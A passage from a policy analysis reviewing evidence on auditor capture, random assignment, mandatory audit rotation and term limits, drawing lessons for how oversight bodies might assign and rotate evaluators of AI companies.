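The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had randomly assigned. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

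Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, and suspiciously many particle readings still fell just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they too reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted more honest auditors, and shows that much of the false reporting came from how plants hired and paid auditors.

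Plants also polluted less under the new rules. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. In wastewater, average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, was about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with 300 at the other plants. Plants had good reason to take an honest audit seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the trial, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An accurate report on an AI model would probably change a company's behavior less if nobody could act on it.

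Adding inspections without changing incentives had less effect. In a separate part of the trial, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), recently retired staff of the regulator made extra inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties hardly increased. Pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers called this analysis preliminary. One of their explanations is that the regulator already knew about most of the worst polluters.

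### How much of this was random assignment?

In the Gujarat trial, every plant under the new rules got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. The trial therefore doesn't show how much any one of them contributed, and it isn't proof that assigning AI auditors by lot works. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the measures separately, and they also doubted that some of them would work alone.

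If Gujarat had adopted only random assignment, plants could no longer have shopped for a lenient auditor, but an honest auditor could not have afforded to do the work at the old prices. Higher fees alone would have left plants free to hire whichever auditor gave them good results. Back-checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, since leniency still won them clients. Because the three measures reinforce one another, there is a good argument for adopting them together, and the results should not be credited to random assignment alone.

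Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when auditors' bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped even after auditors had become independent of the plants. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the bonuses started for all auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

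The reform was fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $580 per plant per year, of which $400 paid for proper auditing and $180 for back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator later acted on the recommendation to assign auditors randomly and pay them a preset fee. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped to fund the trial.)

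A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of random assignment. Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors of their own towns' budgets. The national reform replaced this with random assignment, and *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched at different times. Each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, while the rest of the austerity package that included the reform took effect at once, as Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains. Vannutelli could therefore separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the other measures.

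Random assignment broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly by increasing their capacity to raise taxes. The improvement was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest, and it was also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli takes the latter result as a possible sign of a trade-off between bias and information.

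The Italian evidence is the best available reason to think that assigning auditors by lottery can help without Gujarat's other changes. But a random draw will usually bring in a new auditor, so part of the benefit may come from having someone new examine the accounts. The results also concern the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, which nobody back-checked, unlike in Gujarat.

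Both places also had enough qualified auditors to draw from. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the trial could use. If only two or three organisations were able to examine a frontier AI model, a lottery among them would still stop the company from choosing its auditor, but the company could get to know all of them.

### When a successor can see the evidence

Nobody in the bribery game learns what an earlier official did, so rotation can work only by breaking up pairs. But in a real organisation, the next person inherits the files. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied how this affects reporting at a large multinational bank in Argentina, using records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 business borrowers.

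Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated the firm's risk every month. A bad rating could therefore reflect badly on the officer's earlier decisions. The bank's policy was to move a firm to a different officer after about three years. Because the three-year period began on a different date for each firm, Hertzberg and colleagues could track how an officer's ratings changed as each reassignment approached. They compared these ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms.

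During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default. In the third year this reversed. At the end of the second year, firms with the best rating on the five-point scale were as likely to default as firms one step down, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third, their likelihood of default differed by 28 percentage points.

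The expectation of a handover was enough to cause this. Ratings improved in the same way even when the firm kept the same officer through the third year. Computer-generated ratings based on financial records showed no such pattern, so the change was in what officers chose to report, not in the borrowers.

Officers had good reason to fear that a successor would reveal problems they had not reported. An officer who downgraded a firm during the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor revealed the problem instead. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no career damage, since nobody could blame them for loans made before they arrived.

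These officers were protecting their own reputations and, as far as anyone knows, were not doing favors for borrowers, so the study is evidence more about concealment than about capture. But an AI evaluator who passed a company's safeguards last year is in a similar position, because reporting a serious flaw now may mean admitting to having missed it before.

The threat worked partly because the officers stayed at the bank. All but one still worked there at the end of the seven-year period, so their careers could suffer if a successor found a problem. An evaluator who leaves for an AI company when a fixed term ends has much less to lose at the oversight body. Rotating staff within an organisation may therefore discipline them in a way that term limits don't.

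The honesty was also temporary. New officers' ratings were informative at first, then became less so until the next deadline approached. A surprise handover date might spread the effect more evenly, but that can't be tested under the bank's three-year rule.

A successor might also come from a different organisation. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some US banks on a preset schedule, an arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues studied in 2014. The schedule prevents the bank from choosing the gentler examiner, and each agency knows that another will soon look at the same books. An examiner from another agency presumably also feels less need to protect a predecessor than one from the same agency would.

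Rotation can backfire when the successor has no records to check. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined crop loans at an Indian state-owned bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The borrowers were farmers with no accounts or tax records, so an officer had to judge their honesty and prospects largely from personal knowledge. Because each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, an officer could grant one near the end of a posting and leave the successor to collect it.

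Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the final month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both the departing officer and the successor made less effort, because the bank could not tell whether the first had chosen a bad borrower or the second had neglected a good one. Loans that were due to pass to a new officer but didn't also performed worse. A new officer's inexperience can't explain those defaults, which suggests that officers who expected to leave had become careless in choosing borrowers.

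The same bank did keep one kind of reliable record, which showed whether a farmer had defaulted before. Officers became less likely to lend to previous defaulters toward the end of their postings, presumably because their successors could check that record. Rotation therefore made these officers more careful about what their successors could verify, but less careful about everything else.

A successor can check some findings in an AI evaluation but not others. If a tester reports that changing one setting disables a company's monitoring, a successor with the same access can try it in an afternoon. If the tester concludes from several weeks of conversations that a company's safety staff understand their model well, a successor who disagrees can't show that the conclusion was wrong when the tester reached it. A rotation rule is therefore more likely to work if evaluators must keep their test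 code, raw results and reasons for dropping a finding, and their successors can rerun the tests on the same version of the model.

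## What audit data show about mandatory rotation

Financial auditing is the closest thing to a large-scale test of rotation for AI oversight. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial there, and many countries require them to change auditors after a fixed number of years. Without such a requirement, companies often change auditors for a reason, such as a quarrel or a botched audit, so the effect of the change is hard to separate from the effect of whatever caused it.

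Much of the debate concerns the audit partner, the senior member of an audit firm who leads the team and is responsible for its opinion on a company's accounts. If familiarity is the bigger problem, audits should get worse over a partner's term and improve after a handover, because the new partner takes a "fresh look" at decisions they did not approve, whereas audits should get worse after a handover if lost knowledge is the bigger problem.

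### Rotation laws in auditing

The American accountants' professional body began requiring partner rotation in the 1970s, after Congress had investigated the industry. Lead partners could stay on a client's audit for up to seven years and return after two. Sarbanes-Oxley now requires both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work to leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, as Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) explain in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*.

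The audit firm itself may keep an American client indefinitely. Sarbanes-Oxley required a study of firm rotation, and *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) quotes the study's conclusion that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, raised the idea again in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them hostile, according to *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024). In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a rule. The board never made a formal proposal, and *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (Tysiac) reports that the board dropped the subject after pushback from legislators.

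After the financial crisis, the European Union instead required companies to rotate audit firms. The European Commission doubted that a new partner would criticise a colleague's earlier work, which is a reason to replace the whole firm. Since June 2016, Regulation 537/2014 and a companion directive have required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after at most ten years and partners after at most seven. Member states can vary the ten-year limit. Poland chose five years, with no extension, according to Board Agenda (2017).

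South Africa's audit regulator tried to add mandatory rotation of audit firms to an existing five-year limit on individual auditors. Some firms had kept the same client for 80 to 114 years, and the regulator partly blamed such long relationships for a run of accounting scandals. Its rule let a firm audit a client for ten years, then required at least five years away. The Supreme Court of Appeal struck the rule down in May 2023, two months after it took effect, in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023). The court held that the regulator could set standards of competence, ethics and auditing, but that a limit on which firm a company may appoint was not a standard. It did not decide whether rotation improves audits. Kgwete (2026) objects in *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers* that the court hardly considered the regulator's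 separate power to take steps to protect the public.

By the time the rule was struck down, 91% of listed companies had already changed audit firms, according to CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!*, so the rule had much of its intended effect anyway. But an AI oversight body with power only to write technical standards could lose a rotation rule on the same ground, and companies might not comply early next time.

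### Five years with the same partner

For most of the period since Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies did not have to name their audit partners, so outsiders could not see most rotations. Gipper, Hail and Leuz obtained the PCAOB's confidential records for 2008 to 2014, which covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms. Those clients made up some 85% of US stock market value. In 2,385 cases, a partner left after reaching the five-year limit, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020).

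Gipper and colleagues asked whether audits changed from a partner's first year with a client to the fifth. In their main models, they compared each client with itself over time and controlled for its size, its finances, the audit firm's rating of its risk, and how long the firm had audited it. Audit quality is not directly observable, so they used several indirect measures.

| Measure | Why it might reveal a poor audit | Trend over the partner's five years |
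|---|---|---|
| Accruals (non-cash entries, such as estimates of bad debts) | Managers can use them to flatter results | None |
| Accounts that later needed correction | The auditor missed an error | None |
| Announcements of such corrections | Someone has found an old error | More common in the first two years |
| Warnings that the company may fail | A lenient auditor might leave them out | None |
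| Reports of serious weaknesses in financial controls | A lenient auditor might leave them out | None |
| Statistical scores for the risk of fraud | The accounts resemble those of known offenders | None |
| Faults found by inspectors | The audit lacked enough evidence | None clear |

The one exception, announcements, is the best evidence in the data that new partners take a fresh look. They may be uncovering errors that their predecessors let through. But the accounts that new partners audited were as likely as others to need correction later, so new partners don't seem to have been better at preventing errors.

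Gipper and colleagues found no trend in accruals, although they had enough data to detect a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of tenure. The inspection results are much less precise, because the PCAOB inspected only about a tenth of the audits and the firms' own reviewers checked a similar share. A footnote reports that the chance of a major fault in a firm's internal review rose by 0.8 percentage points with each year of tenure, or about three points by the fifth year, compared with an average of 8.8%. The result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.093), and one borderline result among so many tests could easily be chance. But the effect would be large if real, and reading the audit file measures audit quality more directly than applying a formula to the accounts.

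A smaller study by Kuang and colleagues reached a similar result. According to CPA Practice Advisor, they searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for disclosures of a partner change under the five-year rule and identified 171 cases. They found no decline in audit quality as a partner's tenure grew and no improvement after a new partner took over. Serious misstatements may have become more likely in the new partner's first year or two, but the researchers urged caution because misstatements were rare and the sample was small.

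These results do not show that partners are immune to capture, because every partner studied worked under a five-year limit. The results would be flat if capture never happens and the limit is unnecessary, but also if capture usually takes eight years and the limit prevents it. Gipper and colleagues say that their result does not justify mandatory rotation or show that five years is the best term, and that a longer term might work as well.

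Steady overall quality could also hide two opposite trends. In the earlier invented example with a slow start, the overseer lost a quarter of their independence between the second year and the fifth, but their skill rose enough to roughly offset the loss. Someone who could measure only the overall quality of the work would have seen little change.

### What a handover costs

Rotation did have clear effects on audit fees and hours. Fees dropped in the first year after a rotation and then climbed over the partner's term, while hours started high and then fell. Gipper and colleagues think that companies use a change of partner to bargain, and that a new partner finds it harder to ask for higher fees. The fee discount appeared only where the local audit market was competitive, which fits that explanation.

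The audit firm earned least from a client when it had to do the most work. Large audit firms could absorb the low initial earnings because they recovered the money over the next four years. A small AI auditor might be tempted to skip some of the learning, particularly if the contract was short. A separate handover budget that the company could not bargain down would remove that temptation.

The firms also prepared for rotation through shadowing, in which the incoming partner works alongside the outgoing one before taking over. According to anecdotal accounts, this can start two years ahead. The records don't identify shadowing directly, but the hours at larger clients are consistent with it. Total partner time on those audits rose in the final year of a term, and the new lead partner did not need extra hours afterwards. At smaller clients, total partner time did not rise in the final year,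 and the new lead partner worked more hours in the first year. This evidence is circumstantial, partly because the PCAOB changed how it recorded partners' hours in 2012, so the two halves of the pattern come from different years.

Shadowing probably helps explain why audits did not get worse after a handover, and it may also explain why the newcomer's fresh look had only a weak effect. A newcomer who spends a year learning the audit from the outgoing partner is likely to also pick up that partner's assumptions, including any that were too favorable to the company. In AI evaluation, the outgoing evaluator could hand over the technical material (how the company's systems fit together, how to run the tests) before the newcomer starts, but share their own judgments only after the newcomer has formed a first opinion.

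### Where researchers found benefits

The strongest contrary result comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, had data on audit adjustments, the changes that an auditor requires a company to make to its draft accounts before publication. Each adjustment is direct evidence that the auditor found something wrong and had it corrected. Most researchers see only the published accounts and have to guess what the auditor contributed.

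Adjustments became more frequent around mandatory rotations, both in the departing partner's last year and in the newcomer's first. The fresh-look theory predicts the increase after the handover. The increase before it resembles the behavior of the Argentine loan officers, who gave more honest ratings as a successor's arrival approached. Lennox and colleagues describe this as a kind of peer review.

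Short cooling-off periods may also be too weak, as in China, where audit partners could return to a client after two years. In the favor game, a two-year absence makes the relationship less valuable but does not end it. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, found that partners who returned tended to treat their former clients more favorably than partners who did not. Clients were more likely to get their old partner back if they had faced large audit adjustments just before the two years ran out. A company unhappy with a strict replacement may thus have been able to wait for its old partner, although the researchers also found more innocent reasons for returning, such as the cost of switching.

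Replacing the whole audit firm should in theory do more than replacing one partner. Italy has the longest record, having required firm rotation since 1975. (Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic introduced it and then dropped it, though EU law later brought it back.) But according to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014), Italian auditors served three-year terms that the client could renew twice. The audit firm needed the client's goodwill at the end of the third and sixth years, so it was free of that concern only in the last three.

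The Italian results are mostly discouraging. A study by Cameran and colleagues, summarised in Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, found that firm rotation raised fees and did not seem to improve audits. Italy has also required partner rotation since 2006, so researchers can compare the two. *Empirical evidence* found that firm rotation added nothing after allowing for partner rotation, while partner rotation appeared to improve both the accounts and investors' confidence in them. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts.

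Limiting the terms of both audit firms and partners creates a further problem. Italian audit firms must leave a client after nine years and partners after seven, so if the first partner serves a full term, the second has only two years left. In *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) found that audits were worse when the partner had the shorter term. They suggest that such partners have less to gain from learning about the client, receive too little of the previous partner's unwritten knowledge and face too little checking by a successor. The EU's limits of ten years for firms and seven for partners could similarly leave a second partner with only three years. Both limits are maximums, so an audit firm can avoid this by giving two partners five years each. Rules for AI auditors could avoid it by making the firm limit a multiple of the partner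 limit.

Evidence from the EU as a whole is more favorable to firm rotation. European auditors must describe in their reports the key audit matters, the parts of the accounts that needed most attention. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, looked for a change of perspective in these descriptions and found one when the audit firm changed, whether or not the law had forced the change. Changing only the partner had less influence. Federsel attributes this to audit firms standardising their work and replacing people gradually so that the team never starts from nothing. A new firm may just write differently, so a change in key audit matters does not prove that the audit got better.

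### Why the studies disagree

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Favorable and unfavorable results were about equally common until 2015, and favorable ones were slightly more common after that. The results depended on the question studied, the type of rotation, the method and the country's other rules, so the mixed findings don't necessarily mean that rotation does nothing and the differences are noise.

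The measures of audit quality are poor. Accruals depend on a company's business and its managers' choices as well as on its auditor, and corrections to past accounts capture only the errors that somebody found. The choice of statistical controls can also change the result. In the simplest version of their accruals test, Gipper and colleagues found that audits improved significantly as the partner's tenure grew. The improvement disappeared when they added controls for the client's risk and operations and for the audit firm's own tenure. An earlier American study had found the same improvement in just 90 observations from one audit firm.

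Audit firms also seem to remove some partners early for bad work. Besides the mandatory rotations, Gipper and colleagues counted 1,467 partners who left a client before their five years were up, far more than earlier researchers had assumed. When no retirement, promotion or similar event explained the early exit, the partner's last year was more likely to contain serious inspection findings and accounts that needed correction. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, a follow-up by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found that this link was stronger for larger clients and less experienced partners. A researcher who grouped these cases with mandatory rotations could credit the law with an improvement that came from replacing a weak auditor.

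Audit firms can also punish good work by removing a partner early. Arthur Andersen took the partner Carl Bass off the Enron audit, and KPMG removed Ronald Safran from Xerox's after he challenged how the company booked its revenue. A rotation law doesn't prevent this because it sets only a maximum term. An AI evaluator who asks awkward questions would need protection from early removal as well as a term limit. For instance, a rule could bar the company being evaluated from requesting a change of evaluator and require the oversight body to publish its reasons for making one.

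Partner rotation also replaces very little of the audit. In the American data, the median lead partner worked 293 hours on a client, about 4.5% of the total hours. The rest of the team could stay, and the firm could keep its methods and its interest in next year's fee. The American result fits the idea that the audit firm's desire to keep the client mattered more than the partner's friendships, but it does not establish that.

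Rotating audit firms removes more of the auditor's ties to the client than rotating partners does, but it also loses more knowledge of the client. In the American data, clients changed audit firms 431 times, never because the law required it. New firms charged less and worked longer hours in the first year. They were more likely to report serious control weaknesses, which might reflect a fresh look. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with their audits. Gipper and colleagues attribute both effects to unfamiliarity with the client. Any gain in independence would have to outweigh that first-year loss, and in some countries it may not.

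The six large American audit firms already face annual PCAOB inspections, investor lawsuits and scrutiny by stock analysts. If these keep partners fairly honest, rotation has little left to improve. The same rule might do more where such safeguards are weaker, which is one possible reason for the better results in China.

### Applying the audit results to AI

The American result is mildly reassuring about whether rotation would harm AI evaluation. These audit firms replaced thousands of lead partners without any clear damage, though critics often argue that replacing an experienced overseer must damage the work. The firms paid for extra hours and, at large clients, for overlap between the outgoing and incoming partners. They could also draw on thousands of trained people who work to shared standards. An AI evaluation group with only three specialists in a company's monitoring systems has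 no comparable reserve, so losing one of them to rotation could do far more damage than losing a partner did at the audit firms.

The result is less encouraging about what rotation would achieve. A rule that changes the lead evaluator every five years, while the same organisation keeps the contract and the company keeps paying, closely resembles the American rule for auditors. The audit evidence gives no reason to expect visibly tougher reports from it. However, the comparison may understate the benefit, because AI auditing so far has nothing like the PCAOB's yearly inspections of the large audit firms. Capture could be worse without such inspections, though the audit data cannot show how much worse.

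Requiring evaluators to disclose their tenure may also deserve a trial. The PCAOB now requires audit reports to state how long the firm has audited the client, and *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that auditors became more conservative once this disclosure was mandatory. The effect was not clearly stronger for auditors with long tenures, which suggests that auditors were responding to public attention in general. An AI evaluator's report could include the same disclosure at almost no cost and, unlike rotation, without losing anyone's expertise.

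AI oversight bodies could also collect better evidence than accounting researchers have had. Repeating a financial audit is expensive, so researchers have relied on accruals and corrections for more than twenty years. Many AI tests, however, can be rerun on the same version of a model. If an oversight body recorded how long each evaluator had worked with a company and had a second team repeat a random sample of tests, it could check directly whether evaluators in their fifth year miss more problems or soften more findings than those in their first. It would need to start collecting this evidence before everyone rotates on the same date. Otherwise, a change in the models or the tests could look like an effect of tenure.

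## Term limits and staff turnover as a trade of experience for independence

Elected officials who reach a term limit lose their post, whereas audit partners who reach their limit usually stay at the same firm and move to another client. A term limit gives officials less time to build up favors, prevents them from seeking reappointment, and replaces someone who knows the job with someone who has to learn it. The invented term-length example included the trade between independence and skill but not reappointment, which matters a good deal.

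Comparing officials in their first and last terms mixes all three effects. To separate them, researchers need to compare officials who differ in only one respect, which some oddly drafted term-limit laws have made possible.

### Longer-serving mayors in Italy

Italian towns buy roads, schools and other public works by auction. An engineer sets a maximum price, and firms bid by offering a discount on it. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci examined 28,058 of these auctions from 2000 to 2005 to see whether towns got worse deals the longer a mayor had served.

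Mayors who last several terms aren't a random group, since voters may have thrown out the corrupt ones, or corrupt friends may have helped the survivors win. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore looked at close elections, where luck largely decides whether the incumbent stays. Auctions attracted 11.5% fewer bidders where the incumbent narrowly won than where a newcomer did, and the winning discount was 5.7% smaller. An average project of 540,000 euros cost only about 3,400 euros more. The change in who won the contracts is more revealing. The share of a town's auctions won by its most successful firm rose by about a quarter, and firms from the region won about 5% more often.

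This comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of time in office. The longer-serving mayors had had more time to make friends than the newcomers, but almost none of them could run again (24 of 1,737 in the close-election sample).

The law that created the limit allows a better test. In March 1993 Italy restricted mayors to two terms but did not count terms already served, so mayors first elected shortly before the reform could serve one more term than those first elected shortly after it. By 2000 most mayors in both groups were in their last permitted term, and their prospects of re-election were much the same. In this comparison, an extra term cut the number of bidders by 16.7% and the winning discount by 9.9%, and raised the top firm's share of auctions by 36.7%. The effect on local firms was no longer clear. The reform also changed how towns elected their mayors, so the two groups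 may differ in other ways, but two quite different methods give similar answers, which is reassuring.

Coviello and Gagliarducci found little sign that experience had taught the mayors which builders are worth paying extra for. Each extra term added about a month to delays in finishing the works, and veteran mayors also tended to pay more for standard supplies, whose quality varies little. The researchers think collusion is the most likely explanation, since a mayor and a contractor need time to establish a corrupt relationship, but they have no direct evidence of wrongdoing.

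### Officials who cannot run again

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on nearly 500 municipalities to estimate how much federal money was lost to rigged purchases, inflated invoices and theft. Brazilian mayors may serve two consecutive terms. About 7.4% of the audited money was tied to corruption under second-term mayors, who could not run again. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, a difference Ferraz and Finan put at 27%.

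Second-term mayors may have been more corrupt partly because they had been in power longer and had learned how to steal, but losing the chance of re-election is the more convincing explanation. The gap did not shrink when Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who had held the office before (3.8 points), or only with those who went on to win re-election (4.0 points). Second-term mayors also did not commit clearly more of the violations that voters seldom notice, such as accepting too few bids for a contract that a firm then carried out.

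The gap was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, and about nine points in towns without local media. The threat of exposure or prosecution may have restrained both groups of mayors. If so, outside scrutiny can replace some of the discipline that a term limit removes.

In Italy, by contrast, mayors who could not run again did slightly better. Their auctions drew about 10% more bidders and local firms won less often, though prices were no lower. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that these mayors still had careers to think about, since 46% of them later won another post in the same administration, for example as a town councillor. In Brazil, only 12% of second-term mayors won their old job back at the 2008 election, and 9% ran for higher office. A term limit seems to do less harm when officials still have a reputation to protect.

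The Brazilian result is hard to apply to overseers because the effect of seeking another term depends on who grants it. A mayor who wants another term has a reason to avoid corruption, since it harms the voters who decide on reelection. If the audited company decides whether to renew an AI auditor's contract, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so ruling out renewal should improve the auditor's work.

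Even officials who answer to the public may serve it badly by trying to please it. Smart and Sturm (2013) model politicians who know more than voters about whether a policy works. Some share the voters' interests and others are biased. A well-meaning politician who wants re-election may reject a policy they know is right because a biased politician would choose it too. A term limit makes re-election less valuable, so politicians have more reason to act on what they know. An evaluator who depended on public approval might hesitate to report that an unpopular company's model had passed its tests.

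### What governors gain from a second term

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, tried to measure the competence lost under term limits separately from the lost motivation. Between 1965 and 1992, fourteen US states that had allowed governors only one term in a row began to allow two. They used data on these states from 1950 to 2000, with governors limited to a single term as the baseline. First-term governors who can run again are as new to the job as the baseline group but have an election to win. Governors in a second and final term, like the baseline group, have no election to win, but they have more experience and have already won reelection.

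| Compared with governors limited to one term | Effect of being able to run again | Effect of having reached a second term |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Extra interest on state debt | 0.058 percentage points lower | 0.068 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

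Motivation and competence mattered about equally, so a one-term limit harmed these states in both respects. Under a two-term limit, a governor's greater competence roughly made up for weaker motivation in the final term. Alt and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers found that the harm from term limits faded over the decades. The limits had become longer, so more term-limited governors had already won re-election.

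They count low taxes and spending as good performance because voters tend to punish governors who raise them. That is debatable, since a governor who kept both low by neglecting the schools would also score well. Their measure of competence also combines what governors learn on the job with the effect of voters removing weak ones, and the data cannot separate the two.

The political scientist Anthony Fowler, who reviewed the research on term limits in 2024, stresses that they remove high-quality officials as well as poor ones. An oversight body would need to know which kind it was losing. A longer term preserves what officials have learned, but it also keeps weak appointees in place longer unless somebody reviews them partway through and can dismiss them.

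### New legislators and experienced lobbyists

Many supporters of term limits for US state legislators hoped that newcomers would owe less to lobbyists. Carey, Niemi and colleagues record in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* that twenty-one states adopted limits in the early 1990s and that the limits began forcing members out in 1996.

In 2003, 32 of the 80 members of California's Assembly were new, more than half of them because of term limits. Lobbyists tutored them on subjects from the tax code to federal welfare money, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing*. In a 2001 survey cited in the article, 74% of lobbyists said legislators knew less about the issues than before the limits. The head of a California campaign group told the newspaper that the limits had "failed abysmally" if the aim had been to reduce the influence of special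 interests.

Other research suggests that much of the lost power went elsewhere in government. *On the Outside Looking In* reports strong agreement among lobbyists surveyed in five states with term limits that influence had moved from the legislature toward the governor and administrative agencies. Apollonio and La Raja cite several studies in which interest groups also gained influence.

Most of this evidence is opinion, often from lobbyists themselves. Lobbyists may be right that legislators know less and still have gained no influence over them. Turnover also ends old friendships, so it should hurt lobbyists who sell access to people they know, while helping those who can explain a difficult bill. These surveys don't support the claim that term limits strengthened all lobbyists.

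The surveys illustrate how newcomers can come to depend on the people they are meant to be independent of. At an AI oversight body, permanent technical staff could teach newcomers what they would otherwise learn from the company under examination.

### One long term instead of renewable short ones

An institution can abolish reappointment and still have long terms. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights used to serve six years and could seek re-election. To stay, a judge needed a new nomination from their own government, and judges normally sit in cases against the country that nominated them. The parliamentary assembly that elects the judges made the final choice, but a government could end a judge's chances by leaving them off its list.

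Since June 2010, when a treaty amendment called Protocol No. 14 took effect, judges at the European Court of Human Rights have served a single nine-year term. The member states made the change to strengthen judges' independence. A 2008 study of dissents at the court by the political scientist Erik Voeten had found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments.

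A single nine-year term gives a judge time to learn the work and use that knowledge. Two six-year terms would have given more time, but only to judges whose governments were content with them. But nobody can drop a mediocre judge after six years, so the initial selection has to be better. Some judges also need work when they leave, and the best posts at home may depend on the same government.

A single long term makes most sense for an AI oversight body when the only people who could decide on renewal would gain from leniency, as a company or a minister promoting the industry would. The case for renewable terms is stronger if an independent panel could decide based on the quality of the work, because it could remove weak evaluators and keep good ones.

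### What it costs to replace people

Researchers usually know who left a public body but not how much its work suffered. Schools are an exception because pupils take standardised tests. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied Brazilian municipalities in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022). These municipalities run most of the country's primary schools and often appoint headmasters for political reasons. The study compared places where a new party barely won the mayor's office in 2008 or 2012 with places where the ruling party barely held on.

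In a 2018 version of their study, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 for teachers. Test scores fell by roughly 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). Those losses are about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

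Local schools that the municipality did not control kept their staff and their scores, so a general problem such as rising crime or a weak local economy cannot explain the drop. Municipal spending did not fall either. New headmasters had less experience and new teachers less education, but Akhtari and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only part of the drop. Staff in the affected schools also gave worse reports of teacher training, meetings and cooperation with colleagues. Replacing many people at once seems to damage how an organisation works, beyond the loss of each person's skills.

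A planned rotation should do less harm than the turnover described here. The new parties replaced many people in a short time and with little preparation, and Akhtari and colleagues suspect they did so partly to reward supporters. Similar harm could still occur if a new government replaced the staff of an AI institute, or if a whole cohort of evaluators on fixed terms left in the same year.

International organisations have more experience with planned moves. *Managing Turnover*, by Heinzel and Tobin, reports that 45 of the 54 main international development organisations mention a rotation or mobility policy in public documents. The World Bank follows a "3-5-7 rule", under which staff stay in an assignment for at least three years, look for a new one by the fifth, and get active help in moving after the seventh. Earlier researchers found weaker results on World Bank projects whose team leaders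 had changed. Heinzel and Tobin have also linked unexpected departures to worse purchasing practices and more complaints to the Bank's inspection panel. These are correlations, and some leaders may have left because their projects were failing, so the departures may not have caused all of the problems.

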